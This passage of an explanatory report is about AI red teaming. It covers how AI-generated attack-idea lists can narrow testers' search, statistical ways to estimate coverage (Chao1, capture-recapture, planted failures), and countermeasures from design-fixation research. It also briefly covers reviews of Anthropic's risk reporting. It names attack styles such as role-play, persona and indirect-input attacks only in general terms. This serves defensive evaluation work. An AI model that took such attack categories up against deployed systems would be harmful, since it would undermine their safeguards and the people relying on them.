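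Anthropic's reports also cover the risk that AI will automate research and development. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic's case did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. They had much greater access for the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive nonpublic data and a private version of the report. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews assessed different models and reports, so we can't use them to measure what the extra access contributed.

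Anthropic also asked its own model, Claude, for objections, and included the review in the misalignment section of the published report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began its review by pointing out its conflict of interest.

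A model with that access can find omissions that an outsider would probably miss, such as an incident that employees discussed on Slack but left out of the draft. However, as The Next Web describes it, the review checked the report against what Anthropic already knew. It could miss a pathway that nobody at the company had considered, because there would be no record of it to compare with the draft. An outside reviewer who read Claude's review before forming their own objections would start with the eight pathways and Claude's comments on them, both from the same company.

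## Measuring whether coverage has narrowed

Nobody has a complete list of the ways a chatbot or a network can fail, so a red team can't calculate what share of the failures it found. Researchers have to use indirect measures of narrowing, comparing testers who had a list of AI-generated attack ideas with similar testers who didn't, ideally assigned at random. Things other than narrowing also affect every available measure.

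### Categories covered

The simplest measure uses a taxonomy, which is a fixed scheme of attack or failure types:

category coverage = categories with at least one attack ÷ all categories in the taxonomy

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores automated attackers in this way, using six categories of threat. The measure detects when a team ignores a whole area, such as privacy. But it counts one attempt the same as a hundred, so testers who send 99 probes about unsafe advice and one about privacy have covered both categories.

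A measure of evenness would reveal this imbalance. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies methods from ecology to software testing, including an index that ecologists use to describe how evenly animals are spread across species. Let pᵢ be the share of attempts in category i, and S the number of categories. Then

evenness = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ÷ ln S

With two categories, an even split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. The score would fall if a list of attack ideas drew most attempts into a few categories, even if the number of categories stayed the same.

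Neither score helps if the taxonomy has the same gaps as the list. That is a risk when both come from the same table, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues. It's safer to have people who haven't seen the list write the categories, perhaps from records of past incidents. The people who sort attacks into those categories also shouldn't know which testers had the list.

### Similarity to the list

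To find out whether testers stay close to an AI-proposed list, researchers can compare each attack with the list item it most resembles. They also need the same figure for people who never saw the list, because some of those people will think of listed attacks on their own:

excess similarity = average similarity with the list − average similarity without it

In Smith and colleagues' experiment with imaginary creatures, for instance, conformity was 24% with examples and 11% without, so the examples account for only 13 of the 24 percentage points.

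Excess similarity detects copying, which isn't necessarily harmful in red teaming. Testers who run every item on a useful list will score high, as they should. The score is more informative if researchers compare only the attacks that testers wrote themselves.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* also reports a novelty score, which is an attack's distance from known examples. A high novelty score doesn't show that coverage is broad. If ten testers all send the same new attack, every copy is far from the known examples and scores as novel.

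### Overlap between testers

Homogenization should make different testers' findings overlap more. For two testers,

overlap = findings both made ÷ all distinct findings

If two red teamers each find 20 failures and share 10, they have 30 distinct findings and an overlap of 33% (10 of 30). If they share 16, they have 24 distinct findings and an overlap of 67% (16 of 24). For a larger group, researchers can average the overlap over every pair.

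But, as with the penetration testers, overlap can rise just because people find more, so more overlap suggests narrowing only if the testers found about as many failures as before.

### Distance between texts

Researchers who have thousands of attacks often avoid sorting them by hand. They turn each attack into an embedding and calculate

average distance = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

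Tava compared only attacks on the same harmful request, which keeps varied subjects from being mistaken for varied methods. The measured variety still fluctuated. In one run, the variety of the attacker's attacks fell to 66% of its original level, recovered to 83% two updates later and then fell again, so a single measurement could have been misleading.

The average distance between attacks can also be large when there are only a few kinds of attack. Suppose a team sends ten attacks, five copies each of two different ones, and the distance between those two is 0.8. Of the 45 pairs, 25 combine different attacks and 20 combine identical ones, so the average distance is 0.44. Another team sends ten different attacks, each at a distance of 0.4 from all the others. Its average is 0.40, so by this measure the team with two different attacks appears more varied than the team with ten.

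Counting near-duplicates would expose the copies. Tava counted pairs of attacks with a similarity above 0.95, alongside the average distance.

Checking for near-duplicates doesn't reveal a tactic that an attacker keeps rewording, however. Beutel and colleagues found that one of their attackers scored well on traditional diversity measures even though it often relied on a fairly small set of tactics, so they designed a measure that focuses on an attack's style or tactics. The word-based diversity score that Deng and colleagues used in *PersonaTeaming* also misses reworded tactics.

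### Findings that are not on the list

The worry about AI-proposed lists is mainly about off-list failures, so it seems natural to calculate

off-list share = valid off-list findings ÷ all valid findings

The off-list share can fall even when no failures are missed. Suppose testers without a list find 12 failures, six that the list would have pointed to and six that it wouldn't. Similar testers with the list find all 12 of those, plus eight more that the list pointed to. The off-list share drops from 50% to 30%, although the testers with the list found everything the others did.

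The number of distinct off-list failures is a better guide. If it had fallen from six to two, the list would probably have led the team to miss some failures. Researchers have to apply the same list to both teams' findings and decide in advance what it means for an item to "point to" a failure. If "try role-play" counts as pointing to every failure that involves a persona, almost none of the failures found by using a persona will count as off-list.

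### Planted failures

Researchers can avoid the problem of the unknown total by planting failures themselves. In a test copy of a shopping chatbot, for example, they might add a hidden rule to give a staff discount to anyone who mentions the warehouse. They put half of the planted failures on the AI-proposed list and leave the other half off, then calculate for each half

recovery = planted failures found ÷ failures planted

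| Invented example | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed planted failures found | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Off-list planted failures found | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All planted failures found | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

With the list, testers found three more listed failures but two fewer off-list ones, so the total alone suggests that the list helped slightly. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found a similar pattern when a computer marked where people should look in an image.

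One half of the failures might be easier to find than the other. Researchers can guard against this by making two versions of the list, one for each half, and giving each version to half of the assisted testers. They also need many testers, because one person finding three failures instead of five could easily be chance.

The number of planted failures may affect how people search. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files with a known number of vulnerabilities. Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one each, but only 46% in C files that contained nine. Current models are much stronger and people may behave differently, but a tester who has found four planted failures in an afternoon may decide that is enough. Spreading the failures over several copies of a system would make each copy more realistic.

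Measuring how many planted failures red teamers find only tests coverage of the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. If an AI proposes both the list of attack ideas and the planted failures, it may leave the same things out of both. People who haven't seen the list should choose at least some of the planted failures, preferably from real incidents.

### Comparing equal numbers of reports

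A group that reports more failures will usually report more distinct ones, even if its members search in the same few places. This affects the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, where the assisted group made many more reports. Researchers can adjust for this with rarefaction, a method from ecology that estimates how many distinct findings the group with more reports would have had if it had made only as many reports as the other group.

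Suppose a group made N reports, of which xᵢ describe finding i. If we draw n of those reports at random, the average number of distinct findings in the draw is

Σ [1 − C(N − xᵢ, n) ÷ C(N, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the draw contains no report of finding i.

| Invented example | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
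| Reports | 40 | 20 |
| Distinct findings | 16 | 14 |
| Findings reported once | 8 | 10 |
| Findings reported twice | 4 | 2 |
| Findings reported more often | 4, six times each | 2, three times each |
| Distinct findings expected in 20 reports | 11 | 14 |

If we draw 20 of the first group's 40 reports, we expect to keep four of the eight findings reported once and about three of the four reported twice. We will almost always keep all four of the common ones, which makes about 11 findings, compared with the other group's 14. The group with the list found more overall, but its reports were less varied.

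A manager may still prefer the 16 findings because, if both groups worked the same hours, the group with the list found two more distinct failures for the same wages. Rarefaction only tests whether that group found more because its members searched more widely or because they reported more.

Reports from one person are often related, since a tester who breaks into a login page may report several problems with it. Researchers can account for this by sampling testers instead of individual reports. For example, they can compare the distinct findings in all the reports from five randomly chosen testers in each group.

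### Estimating what nobody has found

The number of findings that only one report describes gives a clue to how many failures remain. If most failures have turned up several times, another report will probably repeat one of them. If most have turned up only once, testers have probably missed others like them. Good and Turing turned this idea into a formula, which Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War:

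chance that the next report is new = findings reported once ÷ all reports

In the rarefaction example, this is 8 ÷ 40 (20%) for the group with the list and 10 ÷ 20 (50%) for the group without it.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of failures. Let D be the number of distinct findings, n the number of reports, f₁ the number of findings reported once and f₂ the number reported twice. Then

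estimated total = D + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

For the group with the list, the estimate is 16 + (39/40) × 64/8, or about 24. For the group without it, the estimate is 14 + (19/20) × 100/4, or about 38. Both groups tested the same chatbot, so the estimates can't both be right. The manager of the group with the list would conclude that the group had found two-thirds of the failures, when it may only have been finding the same ones repeatedly.

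With so few reports, neither estimate is reliable. One more report from the group without the list would have lowered that group's estimate from 38 to 27 if the report repeated a finding the group had made once, or raised the estimate to 62 if the report repeated a finding the group had made twice.

#### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists estimate how many insect species live in a forest from the insects they have caught. Böhme applied their formulas to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of automatically altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path that an input takes through the program's code as a species.

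In one example, a fuzzer tested a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of which had occurred once and 70 twice. Using the Good-Turing formula, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. By the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach, so Böhme recommended continuing. Twelve hours later, it had found about 150 more paths, and the Chao1 estimate had risen to 97.9%.

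That later estimate put the total at about 5,200 paths, with just over 100 still to be found. But by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, nearly 300 more than on the first day. Across tests of six programs, totaling 8.2 months, Böhme found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. Still, the example shows that a search can be estimated as 98% complete and have considerably more to find.

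The formulas assume that the chance of finding each species stays roughly constant, but this fuzzer adapted. It kept inputs that had revealed something new and altered them further, so some paths became easier to reach. Red teamers adapt in the same way when they follow up on an odd reply.

Böhme also points out that the estimates cover only what the fuzzer can reach. Ecologists have the same problem with light traps, which may not attract insects that are insensitive to light. When testers share an AI-proposed list, the Good-Turing figure may fairly estimate how likely the next tester with that list is to report something new, but it doesn't estimate what an attacker who has never seen the list would find.

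*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for the Good-Turing formula, but the guarantee requires each sample to be drawn independently from the same source. Reports by testers who read each other's findings don't meet that condition. Böhme cites a proof that the formula's average squared error is below 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of samples. This limits the typical error to about a hundredth of a percentage point for 63.6 million inputs, but only to about 16 percentage points for 40 reports, which is nearly as large as the 20% estimate in the example.

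#### What counts as the same failure

Both formulas depend on how researchers group the findings. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this with pieces of text sampled from language models. When the researchers grouped only texts that shared many words, nearly every text formed its own group, and the number of possible groups seemed unlimited. Grouping the same texts more loosely let them estimate a total, from about 191 to about 550 groups depending on the task.

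A red team must also choose how broadly to define a failure. If every product that a chatbot wrongly calls safe counts as a separate failure, almost every report will be new, but if all "unsafe advice" counts as one failure, the team will soon seem to have finished. Researchers can choose a definition before they see the results, then check whether their conclusion changes with a broader or narrower one.

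False reports also inflate the Chao1 estimate, because they rarely repeat each other and so tend to count as findings reported once. If the group with the list had also submitted six false reports, each describing a different failure, Chao1 would estimate 46 failures instead of 24. Yu and colleagues examined 411 candidate findings from testers who had an AI agent, and experts rejected about a quarter as unsupported or as repeats of another finding. One assisted tester's report attributed stolen credentials to the wrong machine, which could have made a known weakness look like a new one.

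### How a shared list misleads capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks. Researchers have also long used it to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a piece of software. For two testers,

estimated total = (first tester's findings × second tester's findings) ÷ findings both made

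Suppose two testers search a chatbot independently. Each finds 20 failures, 10 of which the other also finds. The second tester found half of the first tester's failures, so they probably found about half of all failures. Since the second tester found 20, the estimated total is 40. The formula gives the same answer: 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40.

Now suppose the testers work on the same chatbot with a shared AI-proposed list. Each still finds 20 failures, but they have 16 in common because the list leads them to look in the same places.

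| Chatbot with 40 real failures | Independent testers | Testers with a shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Failures each tester finds | 20 | 20 |
| Failures both find | 10 | 16 |
| Distinct failures found | 30 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 25 |
| Failures the team thinks remain | 10 | 1 |
| Failures that do remain | 10 | 16 |

With the list, the team finds six fewer distinct failures but becomes much more confident that it has found nearly everything. The formula treats the testers' agreement as a sign that few failures are left, but the testers agree because they used the same list.

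Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small numbers, doesn't solve this. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 39 for the independent testers and still only 25 for those with the list.

The estimate can also be too low when testers have no list, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose 10 of the 40 failures are obvious, and each tester finds 90% of those and 37% of the other 30. Each again finds about 20 failures, but they have about 12 in common, so the estimate is 33.

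Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If two testers search different areas and share only four findings, the formula gives a total of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment that counted citations by label and by name. An author needs to cite something in only one of these ways, so the two counts overlapped little, which raised the estimate. Giving testers different lists could therefore make a chatbot appear to have more failures than it does.

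#### Errors that the estimate does not reveal

In principle, a very uncertain estimate should come with a range wide enough to warn the team. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether it does. Three logs each recorded some of an AI agent's actions, and a separate ledger counted all of them. Theodoro removed records in simulations and estimated the total with a more elaborate form of capture-recapture.

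When records disappeared independently, the 95% range contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that one of them couldn't record. The range now contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. When the extra loss was much larger, the range usually contained the true number again because it had become so wide, but that also made it much less useful.

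Moderate dependence was therefore the most misleading. This is worrying for red teams, because a list that some testers follow closely and others mostly ignore may well produce it. Theodoro concludes that people have to judge from how the logs were set up whether the method is suitable, since the estimate itself doesn't show this. For a red team, that means finding out which testers saw which list and whether they talked to each other.

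#### A rough estimate for the penetration test

The experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how much these estimates can vary. One group of testers made 104 findings and the other made 62, with 46 in common. Treating each group as a single search gives an estimated total of 104 × 62 ÷ 46, or about 140 findings. Together the groups made 120 distinct findings, so about 20 should remain to be found.

When the agent ran without a human tester, 14 of its 22 findings were among the 120. If we treat the 120 and the agent's 22 as two separate searches, the estimated total is 120 × 22 ÷ 14, or about 189. By that estimate, 69 findings were still missing before the agent's run, instead of 20.

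Neither figure is reliable. Both groups probably found the easiest weaknesses, which would make 140 too low. The agent kept working on one web application and may have found minor problems there that people had no reason to look for, which could make 189 too high. The difference between the two figures matters because the case for narrowing in that experiment depends on how many weaknesses the network had.

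### Why attack success rate cannot show narrowing

Attack success rate doesn't measure whether successful attacks reveal different failures, and a higher rate doesn't reliably mean less variety. When Deng and colleagues used a single persona to rewrite attacks, success rose and diversity slipped, but using newly generated expert personas raised both. Park and colleagues, whose main result was a higher success rate, list their reliance on that metric as a limitation and call for measures that go beyond it.

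Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why two attack success rates may not be comparable. A success rate is an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, given the harmful requests that attackers make, the conditions they work under and the definition of success. If any of these differ, the two rates estimate different things. They liken comparing such rates to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year survival rate.

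A list of AI-generated attack ideas changes which requests testers make. If the list leads them away from requests for weapons, which the chatbot nearly always refuses, and toward questions about supplements, which it often gets wrong, their success rate will rise even if they are no better at attacking. The weapons safeguards may also no longer be tested.

An attack procedure with a high success rate may also be of little use for judging whether a system is safer than others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against risky systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is acceptable improve by a factor of nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds, a failure leaves those odds unchanged, even though the success rate against risky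 systems is the same.

A success rate of zero can be equally uninformative when failures are rare. Suppose testers send 520 prompts and get no harmful replies. Kaur calculates that this lowers the odds that the failure rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by only 23%. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. If most are variants of a few listed attacks, the result is even weaker evidence, and it is hardly evidence at all about unlisted attacks.

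### What a person adds to the AI

An assisted tester may report 15 failures, 12 of which the AI would have found by itself. Counting all 15 as the tester's work hides how little the person's own search contributed. A separate measure avoids this:

added findings = distinct valid findings by the person and AI together that the AI alone did not make

This measure could reveal narrowing that the combined total doesn't show. As models improve, the total may keep rising while people find fewer and fewer failures that the model would have missed. A company that looked only at the total might not notice that its testers had stopped covering the failures the model misses.

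*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares two tools in this way, testing Snyk Code, a conventional program that scans code for vulnerabilities, and an AI agent against a reference set of known vulnerabilities. Snyk Code found 16 that the agent missed, and the agent found 12 that Snyk Code missed, seven of which involved more than one file. Snyk sells the scanner and the benchmark carries its name, which is a reason for some caution about the exact balance, but the method would work equally well for comparing a person with an AI.

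The reference set was incomplete. The AI tools reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that were neither in the set nor among Snyk Code's findings. Researchers who measure what a person adds should likewise have experts judge findings outside the reference set, because those may be the person's most valuable contributions.

A fair comparison also needs the AI to run alone about as many times as it runs with testers. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the assisted group made at least 90 distinct findings that the agent didn't make in its single solo run. But the group had 20 people, each with an agent, and 20 solo runs might have turned up some of those findings, so they can't all be credited to the testers.

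Counting added findings also misses some useful work. A tester who discovers that one of the AI's reports is false adds no finding and may reduce the total, but saves the developers from trying to fix a problem that doesn't exist. To capture this work, researchers can record rejected and corrected reports separately.

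## Countermeasures: what reduces fixation and how to arrange the work

Defixation is any instruction, material or procedure meant to reduce an example's influence on people's ideas. Most tests of it have measured whether people copy the example less. A red team also needs its testers to look for kinds of failure not covered by the attacks they were shown, and testers can stop copying those attacks without doing so.

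### Telling people to avoid the example

Telling people to avoid an example's flaws takes almost no effort, and in some experiments it reduces fixation. In *Following the wrong footsteps*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) asked 89 non-designers to think aloud as they designed. One group saw no example, another saw a flawed example with a description of its problems, and a third saw the flawed example with an instruction to avoid the problematic parts. People tended to follow the example even when it included inappropriate features, but the instruction reduced fixation. A second experiment, with 60 people who did not think aloud, gave the same result. *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2003) appears to describe the first experiment, so the two papers probably report two successful experiments, not three.

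Telling people what to avoid has worked less well in other studies. Jansson and Smith's students included straws in their designs despite the ban, and people inventing imaginary creatures still gave them tails like those in the examples, despite a warning. Fu, Sylcott and Das (2019), in *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation*, cite a study by Koh and De Lessio in which people who read patents to avoid infringing them could still become fixated on them.

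In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly (2018) asked 168 first-year engineering students at Cambridge how to spare people from buying ever-larger bicycles as they grow up. Most of the students saw a sketch of a modular bicycle with parts of various sizes. The instructions beside it ranged from forbidding students to use its features to requiring them to.

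| What students saw | Ideas per student | Ideas that were not bicycles | Ideas with the example's physical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 2.4 | 40% | 12% |
| Example, "make sure you do not use" its features | 1.5 | 15% | 8% |
| Example, "avoid using" them | 1.3 | 11% | 21% |
| Example, no instruction | 1.5 | 10% | 11% |
| Example, "consider using" them | 1.4 | 5% | 44% |
| Example, "make sure you use" them | 1.5 | 16% | 57% |

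Students who saw the example without an instruction used its physical features about as rarely as students who never saw it, so there was little copying for the ban to prevent. But the example did narrow the range of ideas, and none of the instructions changed that. Students without an example proposed about one idea each that wasn't a bicycle, compared with about one for every six students who saw the example. Both groups proposed similar numbers of bicycles, so nearly all of the lost ideas were other kinds of solution.

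Similarly, a red teamer told not to reuse the listed attacks might comply but still assume that an attack has to be a message typed into a chat window.

The drop in ideas may be partly due to a lack of time rather than fixation, since students without an example often skipped the sketch. Vasconcelos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 135 other students and a telescopic bicycle. Students who saw the example again produced fewer ideas, and the instructions again made no difference to how many. However, the researchers compared these students with the original no-example group, so the second result isn't fully independent of the first.

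An instruction to avoid examples may work better when the examples are common ideas. In their first experiment, George and Wiley showed people a list of common uses for an object and warned them not to repeat any. People's ideas became more original. A list of well-known attacks could serve the same purpose for testers if its heading labels them as already tried.

Some evidence also supports teaching people about fixation. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, design teams that learned about fixation reused fewer features than a control group. Teams that used a technique called Bad Ideas became more fixated and produced fewer ideas. General advice to think more broadly seems to do little for people. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) report that step-by-step prompting makes a language model's ideas more varied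 but has essentially no effect on the variety of people's ideas.

### Restating the problem, building prototypes and changing the examples

*A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, by Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, reports a 2008 workshop experiment that tested whether extra material could reduce fixation on an example. The 31 participants, mostly engineering faculty, spent 45 minutes designing machines to shell peanuts in places without electricity. Nine saw only the brief. Twelve also saw a poor example, a press driven by a petrol engine. The other ten saw the same example with four aids: a breakdown of what the machine must do, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

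Faculty who saw the example without the aids had fewer ideas than those who saw only the brief, and reused more of the example's features. On average, those who also received the aids reused fewer features, proposed fewer petrol engines and considered more energy sources than those who saw only the example. These differences just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with p-values of 0.08 to 0.09. Participants received all four aids together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

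The list of energy sources is the most relevant aid for red teaming because it gives kinds of solution without showing a finished design. A similar list for a chatbot might include the sources of its input, such as users, web pages and uploaded files.

Linsey and colleagues also asked the faculty, who taught and studied design, how the example had affected them. They knew it had influenced them, but those who saw it without the aids tended to think the influence was good. A red-team manager who asks testers whether a list narrowed their search shouldn't put much weight on the answer.

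More than one study supports building prototypes to reduce fixation. Fu and colleagues' review cites Youmans, who found less fixation when people built physical models, and Viswanathan and Linsey, who argue that such models both reduce fixation and improve the quality of ideas. Viswanathan, Esposito and Linsey (2012), in *Training Tomorrow's Designers*, suggest that building helps students spot an example's bad features for themselves. Red teamers get similar feedback when they run an attack, because a refusal quickly exposes a weak idea. But a successful attack reveals no flaw, so running it gives them no reason to try something else.

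Examples from distant fields have given mixed results. Fu and colleagues cite one study in which distant examples caused less fixation, another in which they didn't always do so, and a third in which examples close to the problem were more helpful. The experiments with word puzzles and imaginary creatures also gave conflicting results on breaks, so a manager can't rely on a break to undo the effect of a list.

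How specifically an example is worded may matter more than its distance. Earlier experiments mostly used very specific examples, and people stayed close to them even when told to avoid them. *Specificity and Abstraction of Examples* reports that abstract examples reduce fixation instead. The suggestion "Ask for something harmful as part of a story" would then narrow red teamers' ideas less than a complete story would, but the finding comes from a creative task, not from attacks on a system.

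### When AI suggestions arrive and how they are labelled

In *Creative Momentum Transfer* (2025), Fan, Liu and colleagues varied the timing and labelling of AI suggestions. In two rounds of five to seven minutes, 247 people wrote ideas for reducing plastic pollution in cities. Some saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 at the start of the first round. Others saw the same suggestions at the start of the second, after writing ideas of their own, and a control group saw none. The suggestions were headed either "AI-generated ideas" or "Ideas from others".

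Early suggestions produced the best-rated answers. On a seven-point scale, experts rated the final answers of people who saw labelled suggestions early 6.0 on average, compared with 4.9 for the control group. Answers from people who saw suggestions late scored in between. The suggestions raised ratings of novelty and usefulness, but ratings of originality did not differ significantly between the groups.

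The researchers also used embeddings to measure how far each answer was from the suggestions. Final answers averaged a distance of 0.84 in the control group and 0.59 among people who saw labelled suggestions early. People who saw them late moved toward the AI's text by as much as 0.23 between rounds. The published averages imply that those who saw labelled suggestions late finished at about 0.63, almost as close as those who saw them early. Much of this change was a move toward the same few suggestions, though Fan and colleagues call it a pivot that encourages more divergent thinking.

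Writing their own ideas first therefore did little to stop people's final answers from resembling the AI's. It could still help keep a red team's search from narrowing, because red teamers don't have to merge their ideas into a single answer. A tester who writes down eight attacks before seeing the AI's list can run all eight, however much the list influences later ideas. Fan and colleagues did not report how many first-round ideas people kept in the second round, or how similar people's answers were to one another.

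*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes an experiment on advertisements by Chen and Chan. The similarity between different people's advertisements rose by 60% when an AI wrote them and by 32% when it reviewed them. Starting from one's own draft may reduce homogenization without preventing it, although the two cases differed in what the AI did as well as when it was used.

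Suggestions may also be more useful when they come later. Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Moss and others in which helpful hints worked better after people had spent some time on a problem than at the start. The experiment was about solving a problem, so it doesn't show whether waiting helps red teamers find more kinds of failure.

Labelling the suggestions as AI-generated increased fixation in the plastic-pollution experiment. Averaged over both timings, people who saw the AI label finished at a distance of 0.61 from the suggestions, compared with 0.73 for people who saw the other heading. They also felt more influenced. Removing the label would be a poor remedy, since 64% of the people who didn't see it guessed that an AI had written the suggestions. Testers who use a company's AI tool will know where its ideas come from, and they need to know in order to judge them.

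Managers have no firm basis for giving suggestions only to beginners or only to experts. In this experiment, people who had thought of more uses for a brick beforehand gained more from suggestions, but in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, the less creative writers gained most.

### Using varied personas as sources

If people's ideas become alike because a model gives them all similar suggestions, more varied suggestions should help. Wan and Kalman tested this by extending Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. They had a model invent ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and styles of thinking, then write 30 plots as each persona. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where 100 means identical.

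| Plots compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Thirty plots from one plain prompt | 91.0 |
| Plots from the same persona | 87.4 |
| Plots from different personas | 82.9 |

A group would therefore get the most varied material if each person received plots from a different persona. Personas may not explain all of the improvement over the plain prompt, because the researchers used GPT-4o for the personas and GPT-4 for the plain prompt.

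In the second part of the study, people wrote stories with or without access to the persona plots. The stories written with them were about as diverse as those written without AI, and there was some evidence that a single plot made them more diverse. This result is promising, but the study could have missed a loss of diversity, particularly since its statistical power was limited. The experiment also compared persona plots only with no plots, so the contrast with ordinary AI suggestions depends on Doshi and Hauser's earlier results.

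Personas vary less than real people do. *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which simulated people with detailed life stories each produce an image for a designer. The images were more diverse than those from a generic assistant, but only partly matched the diversity of comparable groups of people. For both real and simulated people, open questions about their preferences led to more varied images than questions about one feature at a time. For red teaming, this suggests asking a persona what it would try to do with the system instead of taking it through the company's categories of harm.

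Choi and colleagues also found that the personas could produce stereotypes. A simulated elderly user who asks only about medication, for example, would make a list of attacks sound more varied without broadening it much.

### Open and blind contests

People also get examples from each other, and organisers of design contests can decide whether to allow this. De Freitas and colleagues summarise several studies that compared open contests, where designers can see the leading entries, with blind contests, where they can't. Entries in open contests were better on average, because designers could learn from what had worked, but much less original.

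A red team that posts successful attacks in a shared channel resembles an open contest. Average quality matters less to a red team than to someone buying a logo, because a failed attack usually takes only a few minutes. This favours hiding successes, at least at first. However, hiding them means that ten testers might each spend an hour rediscovering the same weakness, and beginners can't learn from their colleagues.

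One compromise is to work blind in the morning and share results in the afternoon. Another is to share altered versions of successful attacks. In design research, De Freitas and colleagues describe showing designers AI-made variants of successful entries that keep the core of a design but change its surface. A red team could also change the product and the wording in a successful attack before sharing it. That might stop testers from copying phrases, but it would still direct everyone to the same technique, and technique is often what most needs to vary in red teaming.

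### Own ideas first, and some testers without the list

The people in these experiments were designing products or writing texts, so applying the results to red teams is partly inference. The best-supported arrangement is to have testers write down their own ideas before they open the list. The timing experiment suggests that the list will influence them once they have seen it, and research on part-list cueing suggests that it could make their other ideas harder to recall. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review.

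Half an hour of writing down ideas might be enough for a day's testing. A fixed time seems safer than a quota, because beginners who struggle to reach ten ideas may conclude that few attacks remain. The drawback is that it takes half an hour, and beginners may write nothing in that time. People can also get stuck on their own first idea, a possibility the University of Michigan's Research Center for Group Dynamics raises in *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others*. Testers should therefore write down several ideas before running any.

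A manager can also keep some testers away from the list for the whole exercise. In an invented example, a tester with the list has a 40% chance of finding a certain listed failure and a 5% chance of finding a certain unlisted one. A tester without the list has a 15% chance of finding each. The team has ten testers who search independently.

| Testers with the list | Testers without it | Chance that someone finds the listed failure | Chance that someone finds the off-list failure |
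|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 99% | 40% |
| 7 | 3 | 98% | 57% |
| 5 | 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 0 | 10 | 80% | 80% |

Withholding the list from three testers lowers the chance of finding the listed failure by about one percentage point and raises the chance of finding the off-list one by 17 points. The loss is small because the eighth, ninth and tenth people to try a listed attack add very little. If the list doesn't narrow anyone's search, the team gains nothing by withholding it but loses little.

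Withholding the list from some testers has a larger downside for small teams. With two testers, withholding it from one raises the chance of finding the off-list failure from 10% to 19%, but lowers the chance of finding the listed one from 64% to 49%. The arrangement also takes some discipline, because a tester who reads the team's shared channel will soon have seen most of the list.

### Dividing the list, showing categories and using machines

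Giving each tester a different part of the list should make their searches less alike and show each of them fewer examples. The experiments on homogenization suggest that this would help, but they did not compare a divided list with a shared one. The drawback is that fewer people try each item. With the invented figures above, ten testers with the full list almost certainly find the listed failure. If only two of them have the item that points to it, and nobody else looks for it, the chance of finding it falls to 64%. The parts also need to contain different kinds of attack, because dividing five versions of the role-play attack among five people would not help.

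A list can also name categories of attack without giving finished attacks, just as the list for the peanut machines named energy sources and not finished machines. Testers then have no wording to copy and have to invent the attack. But categories don't solve the problem of omissions, since the students who saw a pruned diagram of car faults still underestimated the categories missing from it. Beginners may also not know how to turn a category like "indirect input" into an attack, so a tool could show the categories first and reveal a worked example only to testers who ask for one.

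Machines can run the listed attacks, with variations, before people begin, so the team covers the list and people can use their time to look beyond it. This looks like the most valuable arrangement as AI agents improve, but its effect on what people find is an inference. Someone also has to check the machine's reports for false findings, and an attack that fails for a machine may still succeed for a person, so the team can't rule it out.

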